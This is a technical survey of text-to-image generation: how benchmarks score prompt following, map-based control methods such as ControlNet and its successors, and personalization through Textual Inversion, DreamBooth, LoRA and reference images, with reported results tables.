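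Guidance mattered more than size in these tests. A GLIDE model with 300 million parameters scored 70.9 for matching the caption when guided, while one with 3.5 billion parameters scored −27.1 without guidance. The large model's guided pictures beat DALL-E's CLIP-selected ones 87% of the time for realism and 69% for matching the caption.

### How tests score prompt following

A picture can have a high CLIP score even if a cube that should be red is another colour. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) therefore checks each part of a prompt separately. It has 553 prompts made from templates, such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", in six categories: one object, two objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions, and two objects with different colours. The model being tested generates four pictures for each prompt.

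An object detector then draws a box around every object it recognizes. A program checks that the required objects are there and counts the boxes. To check positions, it compares the centres of the boxes. To check colours, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to select one of the colour names. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. On pictures from 2022 and 2023, these results matched human judgements 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between two people.

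T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, covers more kinds of description, including shapes, textures and actions. Its scoring method depends on the category. To check which attribute belongs to which object, it splits "a green bench and a red car" into a question about each object, puts these to a model that answers questions about pictures, and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". It uses an object detector for positions and CLIP for other relations, and averages the three methods for complex prompts. A language model wrote some of the prompts, and not all of them describe a picture. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites one about the flavours of an aged wine.

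### What the early models got wrong

GenEval's first results show that the models of 2022 and 2023 followed prompts unevenly. IF-XL is the largest version of DeepFloyd IF, an open-weight model based on Imagen's design. The figures are percentages of pictures that passed.

| Task | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
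| Two objects | 38 | 51 | 74 | 74 |
| Counts | 35 | 44 | 39 | 66 |
| Two objects, two colours | 6 | 17 | 23 | 35 |
| Positions | 4 | 7 | 15 | 13 |

When Stable Diffusion 2.1 got colours wrong, it often swapped them between the objects. *A Survey of Diffusion Based Image Generation Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows images that version 1.5 generated from the prompt "a yellow dog and a black cat". One had a partly black dog, and another had a single yellow creature with features of both animals.

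Positions were the hardest to control with words. For "a red cube on top of a blue cube", Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out the red cube, while DeepFloyd IF drew both cubes in the wrong arrangement. Ghosh and colleagues found that IF-XL tended to put the first object in the prompt on the left, whatever position the prompt specified. Such a model could draw "a dog to the left of a cat" correctly even if the words "to the left of" had no effect.

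GenEval does not test negation or lettering. A prompt for "a room without an elephant" can easily produce an elephant, because captions seldom describe what is missing from a picture. The training data therefore contains many examples that link the word "elephant" to elephants but few that teach the network what "without" should do. A negative prompt avoids the problem if the software offers one. When asked for lettering, early models typically produced letter-like shapes that spelled nothing.

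### Causes and remedies

One cause lies in the attention weights. For each token, the weights of all the cells form a map of where that word affects the picture. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google researchers found in 2022 that these maps largely determine the layout and settle in the early denoising steps. In one failed picture of a tiger and a leopard, the maps for the two words nearly coincided, which resulted in an animal with a tiger's head and a leopard's spots.

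Attend-and-Excite, a method from 2023, corrects the maps during generation. The user or a program marks the words that must appear, such as "cube" and "sphere". At each early step, the method finds the highest weight in each word's map and computes

$$L = \max_{s}\,\bigl(1 - \max_i A_{i,s}\bigr)$$

where $A_{i,s}$ is the weight that cell $i$ gives to the marked word $s$. If the highest weight is 0.8 for "cube" and 0.3 for "sphere", then $L$ is 0.7, which comes from the neglected sphere. The method shifts the latents slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, which strengthens the sphere somewhere in the picture, and then continues denoising. This helps with missing objects, and often with colours, because a sphere that was never drawn can't be blue. A related method, SynGen, also pulls the map for "blue" towards the map for "sphere" and away from the one for "cube". Both need access to the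 inside of the model, and neither makes it count.

Other errors start in the text encoder, since attention can't recover information that the word vectors don't contain. GenEval offers some evidence of this. Five successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1, each with more training than the last, scored between 41% and 44% overall. Version 2.0, with a larger text encoder trained on different data, scored 51%. The encoder wasn't the only change, so it may not explain the whole gain. When the developers of DeepFloyd IF enlarged the image network and kept the same encoder, the score for two objects with two colours rose from 14% to 35%, but positions hardly improved.

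The training captions are a third cause. People who post pictures online rarely write how many cups are on the table or what is to the left of what, so a model has little chance to learn number and position words from their captions. For DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI trained a separate model to write captions, then trained it further to write long descriptions of the objects, their surroundings, their colours and any visible text. These machine-written captions made up 95% of the captions used to train DALL-E 3. Using the original captions for the rest kept the generator from depending too heavily on the captioning model's style. Short prompts still look unlike the training captions, which is one reason ChatGPT expanded prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3.

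Training DALL-E 3 on captions written by another model improved its prompt following, but it also learned from the captions' mistakes. OpenAI reported that the captioning model was unreliable at describing where objects were, and that DALL-E 3 was unreliable at placing them. The captioning model also invented details, such as the species of a plant in a botanical drawing. When DALL-E 3 drew words, they had missing or extra characters. OpenAI suspected that the text encoder was the cause, because it receives whole words or parts of words as single tokens, so the generator has to learn spelling from pictures.

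### The old tests no longer separate the best models

By 2025, the best models had largely mastered GenEval's prompts, though their GenEval scores understated this. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. People judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's first Nano Banana model, followed 96.7% of the prompts when a language model had expanded them, but its GenEval score was only 82.1%. With the original prompts, the gap was 17.7 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, human judgements and GenEval scores differed by about three points at most.

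The pictures had changed, but GenEval still used the same detector. If a picture correctly shows a suitcase under a table, their bounding boxes overlap, and GenEval may count the position as wrong. *Echo-4o* (2025) gives the example of a correctly drawn green hotdog that the detector rejects because it associates hotdogs with other colours. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on improving pictures during generation, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but its verdicts point in the same direction as the human ones. Many papers claim progress on GenEval based on gains of two or three points, which are much smaller than these errors.

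T2I-CompBench also relies on older detectors and matching models, and Kamath and colleagues note that such models perform poorly on unusual perspectives. They didn't measure T2I-CompBench's error, so it is less clear how far its scores have drifted.

Their successor, GenEval 2, combines the same kinds of elements in longer prompts. Each of its 800 prompts contains between three and ten objects, attributes, counts or relations, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". In the human evaluation, Qwen-Image got 85.3% of the individual elements right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. Most of that gap arises because one wrong element makes the whole prompt wrong. If each element independently has an 85.3% chance of being right, a model should get about 38% of such prompts entirely right. A user who asks for many things at once will therefore usually find at least one of them wrong.

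The models made more errors on some kinds of instruction than on others. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other only 60% of the time. On average, the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art (FLUX.1, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) were also weak at counts and at verbs such as "chasing".

### What the models of 2026 still get wrong

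*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents 801 prompts chosen to defeat the strongest models. They include requests for 23 dice that add up to 131, a compass on a boat whose needle points towards the setting sun, and a page with 12 lines of verse that all end in "-ation". A model that can read images marks the relevant objects with boxes and lines, and a program then counts or measures them. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every hard requirement.

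| Skill | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | FLUX.2 dev | GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 41.5 | 30.4 | 1.4 | 65.4 |
| Scenes that contradict common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 3.6 | 38.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 40.8 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| All nine skills | 23.9 | 14.9 | 3.5 | 40.5 |

Nano Banana Pro had the highest overall score of any image generator in the test. The researchers chose difficult prompts, so the scores don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary requests, but they do show where the models still fail. Lettering, once among the most obvious weaknesses, is now the best skill of both leading generators, though not of the open-weight FLUX.2. Exact quantities and spatial relations are still weak. Newer models are improving, and OpenAI's score rose from 5.2 with GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 with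 GPT-Image-2.5. The test covers nine skills but not negation, so it doesn't measure how reliably these models now leave things out.

The scoring seems reliable for the pictures it covers, since it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. But it excludes pictures in which the judge can't locate the objects, and this happens more often with weaker models. Illegible text is one reason the judge can't locate them, so the weakest models would probably score even lower if these pictures counted.

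In this test, GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote a program that draws the picture. A program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times, while an image generator has to produce the right number without an explicit counter. The program's drawings are more precise but less attractive, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. For prompts that require a calculation, such as the one with the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8, but for prompts about space and perspective it fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

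## Control by sketches, depth maps and layouts

Exact positions, poses and shapes are hard to specify in words, and models often misplace objects even when the wording is clear. In *T2I-Adapter*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that the model is often able to draw the image but lacks the information it needs. For example, Stable Diffusion did badly on "A car with flying wings" but could draw it when given extra guidance about the structure.

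The usual solution is to give the generator a map, a second picture in which each pixel records something about the same place in the wanted image, such as whether an edge runs through it or how far away the surface is. Users can draw a map by hand or have software extract one from a photo.

### ControlNet

The best-known method comes from Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The largest datasets for a particular kind of map usually had about 100,000 examples, 50,000 times fewer than the collection behind Stable Diffusion. Training the whole model further on so little data could make it forget much of what it had learned. ControlNet therefore freezes the model and trains a copy of part of it. For one block of the network, the calculation is

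$$y = F(x) + Z_2\bigl(F_{\text{copy}}(x + Z_1(c))\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $F$ is the frozen block, $F_{\text{copy}}$ is the trainable copy and $c$ is the encoded map. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero.

On the first training step, $Z_1(c)$ is zero, so the copy receives $x$ and gives the same output as the original. $Z_2$ then turns that output into zero, which leaves $y = F(x)$, so the model produces the same pictures as before ControlNet was attached.

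Training can still change the zero weights. Suppose $F(x)$ and the copy's output are both 5, and $Z_2$ multiplies the copy's output by a weight $w = 0$. The result is $5 + 0 \times 5 = 5$, but its derivative with respect to $w$ is 5. If a higher output would reduce the error, training raises $w$ to, say, 0.01, and the output becomes 5.05. On the first step, no corrections reach the copy or $Z_1$ because $w$ is 0, but they can once $w$ changes. When the researchers started the connecting layers at random values instead, ControlNet did about as badly as a version without the copy, which suggests that noise from those layers early in training had ruined what the copy inherited from the original model.

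In Stable Diffusion, ControlNet copies the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block, and adds the copies' outputs to the signals that enter the decoder. During training, the researchers blanked half of the prompts so that the copied blocks would learn to recognize content from the sketch or depth map alone. The pictures looked good throughout training, but at first they did not match the sketch or map. The model then began to follow it quite suddenly, in one run at step 6,133.

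Zhang, Rao and Agrawala trained a separate ControlNet for each kind of input:

| Input | What it specifies | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Canny edges | Thin outlines | 3 million |
| Soft edges | Object boundaries | 3 million |
| Depth map | Distance from the camera | 3 million |
| Cartoon line drawing | Drawn contours | 1 million |
| Straight lines | Walls, buildings, furniture | 600,000 |
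| Scribbles | Rough shapes | 500,000 |
| Pose skeleton | Positions of a person's joints | 200,000 |
| Segmentation map | Which kind of object fills each region | 164,000 or 20,000, depending on the dataset |
| Normal map | Direction each surface faces | 25,000 |

The scribbles were synthetic, made by distorting edges that software had found in photos. Training took between 100 and 600 GPU-hours per model. One depth model needed only 200,000 examples and five days on a single consumer graphics card. Stability AI's depth model had trained on more than 12 million images, but twelve people who tried to tell the two models' pictures apart did about as well as chance.

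The same 12 people, ten of them amateurs, ranked pictures that five methods had made from 20 hand-drawn sketches. On a scale where 5 is best, ControlNet averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch. A light version that replaces the copy with single layers averaged 3.93 and 4.09. With so few people and sketches, the gap is weak evidence that the full version is better, but the light version also failed when the prompt was empty or didn't name the objects.

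### Measuring whether a picture follows its map

Researchers usually check how closely a generated picture follows its input map by extracting a new map from the picture, with the same kind of software that made the original, and comparing the two maps.

For edges, a common score is F1, which combines the share of input edge pixels that appear in the output with the share of output edge pixels that match the input. If the input has 1,000 edge pixels, the output has 1,200 and 550 coincide, F1 is $2 \times 550 / (1000 + 1200) = 0.5$. For depth, the score is an average error, and for poses it is the average distance between corresponding joints. For regions, the score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.

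The extraction software also makes mistakes, so even real photos reached an IoU (intersection over union) of only 0.58 with their segmentation maps. ControlNet's pictures reached 0.35, and the best older method in that comparison reached 0.31.

### Side networks, boxes and corrections

A ControlNet for Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds 361 million parameters to a generator of 860 million and runs at every denoising step. T2I-Adapter is a side network of about 77 million parameters that runs only once per picture. It converts the input map into features at four resolutions and adds them to the generator's encoder. Besides structural maps, it accepts a coarse grid of colour blocks that sets the colours of each area.

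Because the adapter runs once, it can't adjust to the stage of denoising. Mou and colleagues found that guidance had little effect in the middle and late steps, so they concentrated training on the early ones. Their formula draws about 79% of the training examples from the noisier half of the process.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GLIGEN*, let users draw labelled boxes instead of a full map. For the cube and the sphere, a user would draw one box marked "red cube" and a larger one below it marked "blue sphere". GLIGEN turns each label and its corner coordinates into a token, then inserts a new attention layer into each frozen block:

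$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \beta \tanh(\gamma)\, S\bigl(\text{Attention}([v, h])\bigr)$$

The image cells $v$ and box tokens $h$ attend to one another, and $S$ keeps only the results for the image cells. The gate $\gamma$ starts at 0, so $\tanh(\gamma) = 0$ and the new layer initially changes nothing, as with ControlNet's connecting layers. The factor $\beta$ is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the boxes' effect.

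The labels go through the same text encoder as the prompt, so GLIGEN can place objects that had no boxes in its training data, such as a croissant. To test placement, the researchers ran an object detector on the generated pictures and computed average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the detected boxes match the required ones. GLIGEN scored 21.7, while a similar model without boxes scored 0.6. On a harder set with 1,203 kinds of object, GLIGEN's best score was 11.1, compared with 25.2 for real photos.

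Other methods leave the generator unchanged and correct the picture at each step to match the user's map. According to Cao and colleagues, this generally involves training a second network to predict the map from the unfinished picture. Some methods avoid this training by changing the generator's attention maps directly, for instance to strengthen attention to the word "sphere" inside the user's box. Mou and colleagues consider changing attention maps impractical for complex scenes.

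### Diffusion transformers

Newer generators such as FLUX.1 are transformers without the separate encoder and decoder that ControlNet was designed around. *OminiControl* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own image encoder to turn the control map into tokens, which join the text and image tokens in a single sequence. Each image token can then attend to the map directly. The model learns to use the new tokens through a LoRA adapter, which adds 14.5 million parameters, about 0.1% of FLUX.1's total.

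Users can adjust the map's influence with a factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to GLIGEN's gate). The method adds $\log\gamma$ to the attention scores between image and map, which multiplies the corresponding weights by $\gamma$ before the network normalizes them. If 20% of an image token's attention goes to the map, $\gamma = 2$ raises that share to $0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4)$, or 33%, while $\gamma = 0$ removes the map's influence.

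Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 captioned photos:

| Method | Generator | Added parameters | Edge F1 (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 361 million | 0.35 | 923 |
| T2I-Adapter | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77 million | 0.22 | 1,560 |
| ControlNet | FLUX.1 | 3.3 billion | 0.21 | 2,958 |
| FLUX.1 Tools | FLUX.1 | 612 million | 0.20 | 767 |
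| OminiControl | FLUX.1 | 14.5 million | 0.50 | 537 |

ControlNet did worse on the newer, larger generator than on the old one, possibly because it adds its signal mainly in the early blocks. When Tan and colleagues restricted OminiControl to FLUX.1's early blocks in a separate test, its F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

The extra tokens make OminiControl slow. *EasyControl* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by preventing the map's tokens from attending to the text or the forming picture. The map tokens' keys and values then stay the same at every step, so the software can compute them once and reuse them. EasyControl also shrinks the map and adjusts its position codes so that it still lines up with the picture. EasyControl took 16.3 seconds to generate a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, compared with 31.6 for OminiControl and 16.5 for ControlNet. It was about as accurate as OminiControl,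 with an edge F1 score of 0.311 compared with 0.314. *OminiControl2* (2025), a revised version of OminiControl, also reduced the delay, adding 0.60 seconds per picture compared with 1.16 for ControlNet on FLUX.1.

### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model can receive the map piece by piece while it draws. *Efficient Conditional Generation on Scale-based Visual Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives the formula for one such method, ControlAR:

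$$p(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid s + c_1,\; x_1 + c_2,\; \dots,\; x_{k-1} + c_k)$$

Here $s$ is a start token, $x_k$ is the image token at position $k$ and $c_k$ is the control token for the same position. The method adds each control token to the image token before it, so the model already has the map's information for position $k$ when it generates $x_k$. The information has to come first because the model can't move an edge after drawing it. The paper criticizes this method because the added signal doesn't depend on what the model has already drawn and may conflict with it.

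*ControlVAR* (2024) adds control to models that generate a whole picture at a coarse scale and then at finer ones. It trains the model to predict the picture and its map together, then replaces the predicted map tokens with the user's. With this method, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels requires 1,360 tokens, compared with 256 in an ordinary autoregressive model. According to *SCALAR* (2025), scale-based methods like this one still lagged behind ControlAR in adherence and image quality.

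### The best results so far

*PixelControl* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published results on edges, depth and segmentation, from tests of seven methods on maps from 2,000 photos. The second column of numbers covers objects that fill less than a tenth of the picture.

| Method | Depth error, whole picture | Depth error, smaller objects | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 0.451 | 1.490 | 0.493 |
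| OminiControl | 0.366 | 0.476 | 0.485 |
| Uni-ControlNet | 0.372 | 0.430 | 0.552 |
| AnyControl | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.413 |
| PixelPonder | 0.195 | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| PixelControl | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.712 |

Most of the older methods get the general layout right but lose smaller objects, and whole-image scores partly hide the loss. Lin and colleagues attribute it to latents, which compress fine detail, and to control signals that are equally strong everywhere. PixelControl removes noise directly from pixels and strengthens the signal near boundaries. During training, it also extracts a map from its own output and compares that map with the correct one at four resolutions.

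Working in pixels doesn't explain most of the gain. With ordinary control, the same pixel model had a depth error of 0.223, worse than PixelPonder's. The comparison during training helped most with edges, cutting their average distance from the correct position by more than half. This comparison is close to the test itself, so training on it could inflate the scores, as CLIP guidance did for GLIDE. But image quality also improved, so the model probably didn't just learn to score well on the edge detector.

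Scores from different papers aren't comparable because the papers used different pictures or resolutions. OminiControl's edge F1 is 0.50 in its own paper, 0.314 in EasyControl's and 0.485 in PixelControl's, where ControlNet scores slightly higher.

### Where the control fails

A map can contradict the prompt. ControlNet handled a scribble of a house combined with the prompt "delicious cake". But it apparently treated another drawing as farmland seen from above, and the prompt "a glass of water" couldn't correct the mistake. Similarly, a version of GLIGEN trained on human poses drew a person when given a prompt for a robot.

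Li and colleagues generated their robot by applying the pose only during the first 20% of the steps. But stopping the control early reduces precision. When Zhang, Rao and Agrawala switched ControlNet off halfway through, the pictures could depart from the input shapes. Later steps therefore seem to matter more for exact outlines than T2I-Adapter's tests suggested.

Adding boxes can also make a model follow the text prompt less closely. *ReGround* (2024) finds that GLIGEN sometimes omits things the prompt describes. It attributes this to the added attention layer, which changes the image features before they reach the layer that incorporates the prompt.

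A ControlNet trained on full depth maps often produces poor geometry when given a map with values only at scattered points, according to *Depth-to-Image Synthesis-Driven Generative Unguided Depth Completion* (2026).

Users can combine maps by adding the outputs of several ControlNets, or of several T2I-Adapters with a weight for each, but the signals interfere. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that two ControlNets failed to satisfy a depth map and an edge map at once. EasyControl blocks attention between the maps, and without that block, poses changed and objects moved. PixelControl's depth error rose from 0.143 to 0.182 when it also followed an edge map, and the three other methods in that test got worse too. Both maps came from the same photo, so they were consistent. Errors are likely to be larger when a user combines a pose from one picture with a room from another.

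Strict control can also make pictures worse. Sketch-Guided Diffusion corrects the sample at each step. In ControlNet's user study, doubling the strength of this correction raised the method's fidelity score from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its quality score from 3.21 to 2.52.

Automatic measures give less clear results. Stable Diffusion's FID worsened from 6.09 to 15.27 when ControlNet made it follow segmentation maps, while an automatic score for attractiveness hardly changed. Mou and colleagues found the opposite with T2I-Adapter, where segmentation maps improved FID from 24.68 to 16.78. The two papers report such different FIDs for Stable Diffusion without maps that their test conditions must have differed a lot. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala point out that a control method with no effect would keep the original model's better FID, so a method can score better by ignoring the user's map.

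## Control by example images

An example image can show a model which particular dog, toy or face to depict. Sketches and depth maps specify only where things go, and words often can't describe a particular object precisely enough. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) asked people to describe objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, then gave the descriptions to an image generator. The pictures had the objects' most prominent features but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The descriptions also made it harder to put the object in a new setting, possibly because the model followed the description of the object but not the rest of the long prompt.

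### Textual Inversion

Textual Inversion, which the same paper introduced, gives the model a new word for the subject. A text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token in the prompt. The user supplies three to five photos and a placeholder word, $S_*$, and the software searches for the vector $v$ that best helps the model remove noise from those photos:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2$$

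Here $c(v)$ is the encoded form of a prompt such as "a photo of $S_*$". This is the usual training objective of a diffusion model, except that all the weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes. For a photo of a cat, $v$ starts as the vector for "cat". Finding $v$ took about two hours on two GPUs. Afterwards the user can ask for "an oil painting of $S_*$", and the model can still generate everything it could before. The method also works for styles if the examples are paintings and the training prompts have the form "a painting in the style of $S_*$".

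A single vector can't record everything about an object. Gal and colleagues found that the method often captured an object's general character but not its precise shape, and that it couldn't place two learned subjects side by side. Using two or three vectors per subject didn't improve the likeness much and made the subject harder to put into new scenes. Lowering the learning rate kept the vector closer to those of ordinary words, so the model followed the rest of the prompt better, but the subject looked less like the photos.

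### DreamBooth and the problem of forgetting

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes the model's weights instead. It also needs three to five photos, and captions each photo of a dog "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. The word "dog" lets the model use what it already knows about dogs. From four frontal photos of a cat, for example, DreamBooth could draw the same cat from behind. When the researchers used the wrong class word, such as "can" for a backpack, the model sometimes drew cylindrical backpacks.

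Fine-tuning can also damage what the model learned earlier. Every training caption contains the word "dog" and every training photo shows the same animal, so the model gradually learns that "dog" means this dog, a problem called language drift. A user who later asks for "a dog" may get their own pet. Images of the subject can also become less varied and repeat the poses in the training photos.

To prevent this, DreamBooth has the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" before the fine-tuning starts, then trains on those as well as on the photos. Written in terms of noise prediction, the loss is

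$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{"a [V] dog"}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', \text{"a dog"}) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is a photo of the user's dog and $x'$ is one of the generated dogs. The first term teaches the model the new subject, and the second penalizes it for forgetting what other dogs look like. The factor $\lambda$, normally 1, sets the balance between them.

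The researchers tested the second term with DINO, an image-recognition network they used to measure how similar two pictures are. The term reduced the similarity between the user's subject and pictures meant to show random members of the class from 0.664 to 0.493. It also slightly reduced the similarity between the subject's photos and its generated pictures, from 0.712 to 0.684. The term only covers the class word, so fine-tuning could still affect how the model draws other things.

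In a comparison of DreamBooth and Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion, 72 people judged which method reproduced the subject better and which followed the prompt better. They chose DreamBooth 68% of the time for likeness and 81% for following the prompt, against 22% and 12% for Textual Inversion. DreamBooth's failures included a backpack that changed colour with its surroundings, and near copies of the training photos, which could appear when a prompt resembled the original setting.

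### LoRA

DreamBooth takes about five minutes on one data-centre GPU, but it leaves the user with a complete new set of weights for each subject. An adapter can store the change in far less space. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the method for language models. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ is 1,280 by 1,280, so it contains 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 4, $B$ is 1,280 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,280, so each has 5,120 numbers. The adapter therefore trains 10,240 numbers, 0.6% as many as $W$ contains. This limits the changes it can make, because every row of $BA$ has to be a weighted sum of the four rows of $A$. Hu and colleagues expected that adapting a model would rarely need more freedom than this, and on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough even for matrices with 12,288 rows.

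Like ControlNet's connecting layers, $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, the software can add $BA$ directly to $W$ so that the adapter doesn't slow the model down. It can later subtract $BA$ and add another subject's adapter.

Users commonly combine LoRA with DreamBooth's photos, captions and loss. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) improves this combination by learning a different rank for each layer, and it followed prompts better than ordinary LoRA on all 12 subjects in its main test. These methods also work on photos of people who haven't consented, and there is now a trade in adapters that depict real people.

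### IP-Adapter

Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA all need a training run for each new subject. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an adapter that needs only one training run, done in advance on about 10 million captioned pictures. The adapter adds 22 million parameters to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and leaves the original weights unchanged.

CLIP's image encoder first summarizes the reference picture as a single vector, and a small network turns this into four tokens. Earlier adapters had added such tokens to the prompt and sent both through the same attention layers. Those layers had learned to process text, so they lost much of what was specific to the image. IP-Adapter gives the image its own attention layers and adds their output to that of the text layers:

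$$z = \text{Attention}(q, K_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{text}}) + \lambda\,\text{Attention}(q, K_{\text{image}}, V_{\text{image}})$$

The query $q$ comes from the image being generated, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reference image influences it. If the text layers produce $(1.0, 0.2)$ for a cell and the image layers produce $(0.4, -0.6)$, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives $(1.2, -0.1)$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ restores the original model. IP-Adapter also works with ControlNet, so a user can take the pose from a skeleton and the appearance from a photo.

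Four tokens are enough to convey a picture's general content and style but not to reproduce one particular dog. Ye and colleagues say their method can't match Textual Inversion or DreamBooth for consistency with a given subject. They also tried a version with 16 tokens drawn from more detailed image features. Its pictures were closer to the reference but tended to copy the reference's layout.

### Reference photos in the context

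Many current models, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-Edit, Google's Nano Banana series and OpenAI's GPT Image models, accept reference photos along with the prompt. Open models typically add the photos to their sequence as tokens, as OminiControl does with control maps. If each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, a 1,024 by 1,024 photo becomes 4,096 tokens, whereas IP-Adapter uses four. When drawing a dog's ear, the model can attend directly to the ear in the photo.

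The model learns to use reference images during its general training, so users no longer need to fine-tune anything, choose a rare token or store an adapter for each subject. DreamBooth's extra loss term is also unnecessary, because the weights don't change and the model can't lose its ability to draw other dogs. Customers of hosted services can therefore use the technique. A prompt can refer to "the woman in image 1 and the sofa in image 2". It can also refer to a picture the model has just made, which helps users keep a subject the same over several edits.

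Reference tokens add computation to every request, however, while a trained adapter can be merged into the weights. Someone with an open-weight model who wants hundreds of pictures in one style may therefore still prefer to train a LoRA. Fine-tuning also works on autoregressive models. *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models* (2025) applied it to Lumina-mGPT and got a DINO likeness score of 0.671, about the same as DreamBooth's 0.668 on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model.

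### Likeness and prompt following

A model that returned the reference photo unchanged would have perfect likeness but would ignore the prompt. *DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured both likeness to the reference image and adherence to the prompt, using 150 reference images and 1,350 prompts. At least two people rated each result, and their ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

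| Method | Generator | Likeness | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.316 | 0.604 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.453 | 0.679 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.571 | 0.821 |
| IP-Adapter | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.570 | 0.688 |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.755 | 0.541 |

The two IP-Adapter rows show the trade-off most clearly because they use the same generator. IP-Adapter-Plus, which uses more detailed image features, scored 0.185 higher on likeness than the other version and 0.147 lower on prompt following. *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) found a similar trade-off within DreamBooth. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ raised the prompt-following score from 0.279 to 0.310 but reduced the DINO likeness score from 0.603 to 0.571.

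A better method can still improve both, as DreamBooth did over Textual Inversion on the same generator. LoRA's contribution to the high scores in its row is less clear, because it was used with Stable Diffusion XL, a stronger generator than version 1.5. *LoCA* (2026) tested LoRA on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it preserved the subject but often failed to add what the prompt requested, such as a chef's outfit.

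Human faces were especially difficult for some methods. When GPT-4o rated the same pictures for likeness, DreamBooth with LoRA scored 0.751 on animals but only 0.311 on people, while IP-Adapter-Plus scored 0.900 on animals and 0.845 on people. Peng and colleagues also found that DINO often disagreed with human raters because it gives too much weight to overall shape and colour, so small differences in DINO scores are a poor guide to whether a person would recognize the subject.

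A high likeness score can even be a sign of failure. If a user asks for a laughing face in profile and the model pastes in the neutral, frontal face from the reference photo, a face-recognition program may rate the result highly. *WithAnyone* (2025) calls this "copy-paste" and attributes it to a shortage of training sets with several photos of each person. Without such sets, developers train models to reconstruct the reference photo itself, which rewards copying. The researchers collected paired photos and trained a model on them with a loss that compares identities, which reduced copying while keeping the likeness high.

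*Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026) reports that methods that preserve a person's face well tend to do worse on clothing and overall appearance, and vice versa. Among the commercial models it compared, GPT-Image-2 preserved the whole person best.

### Several subjects in one picture

When given several reference images, the model also has to avoid mixing up their subjects. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) measured how well faces matched their references as the number of people grew. MH-OmniGen, an open method, scored 65.3 with two people and 38.0 with five. GPT-Image-1's score fell less, from 31.8 to 24.9, but its faces resembled the references less in both cases. It was the most reliable at drawing the right number of people. *AnyPhoto* (2026) tries to stop faces from blending by giving each person a location and blocking attention between the regions of different people.

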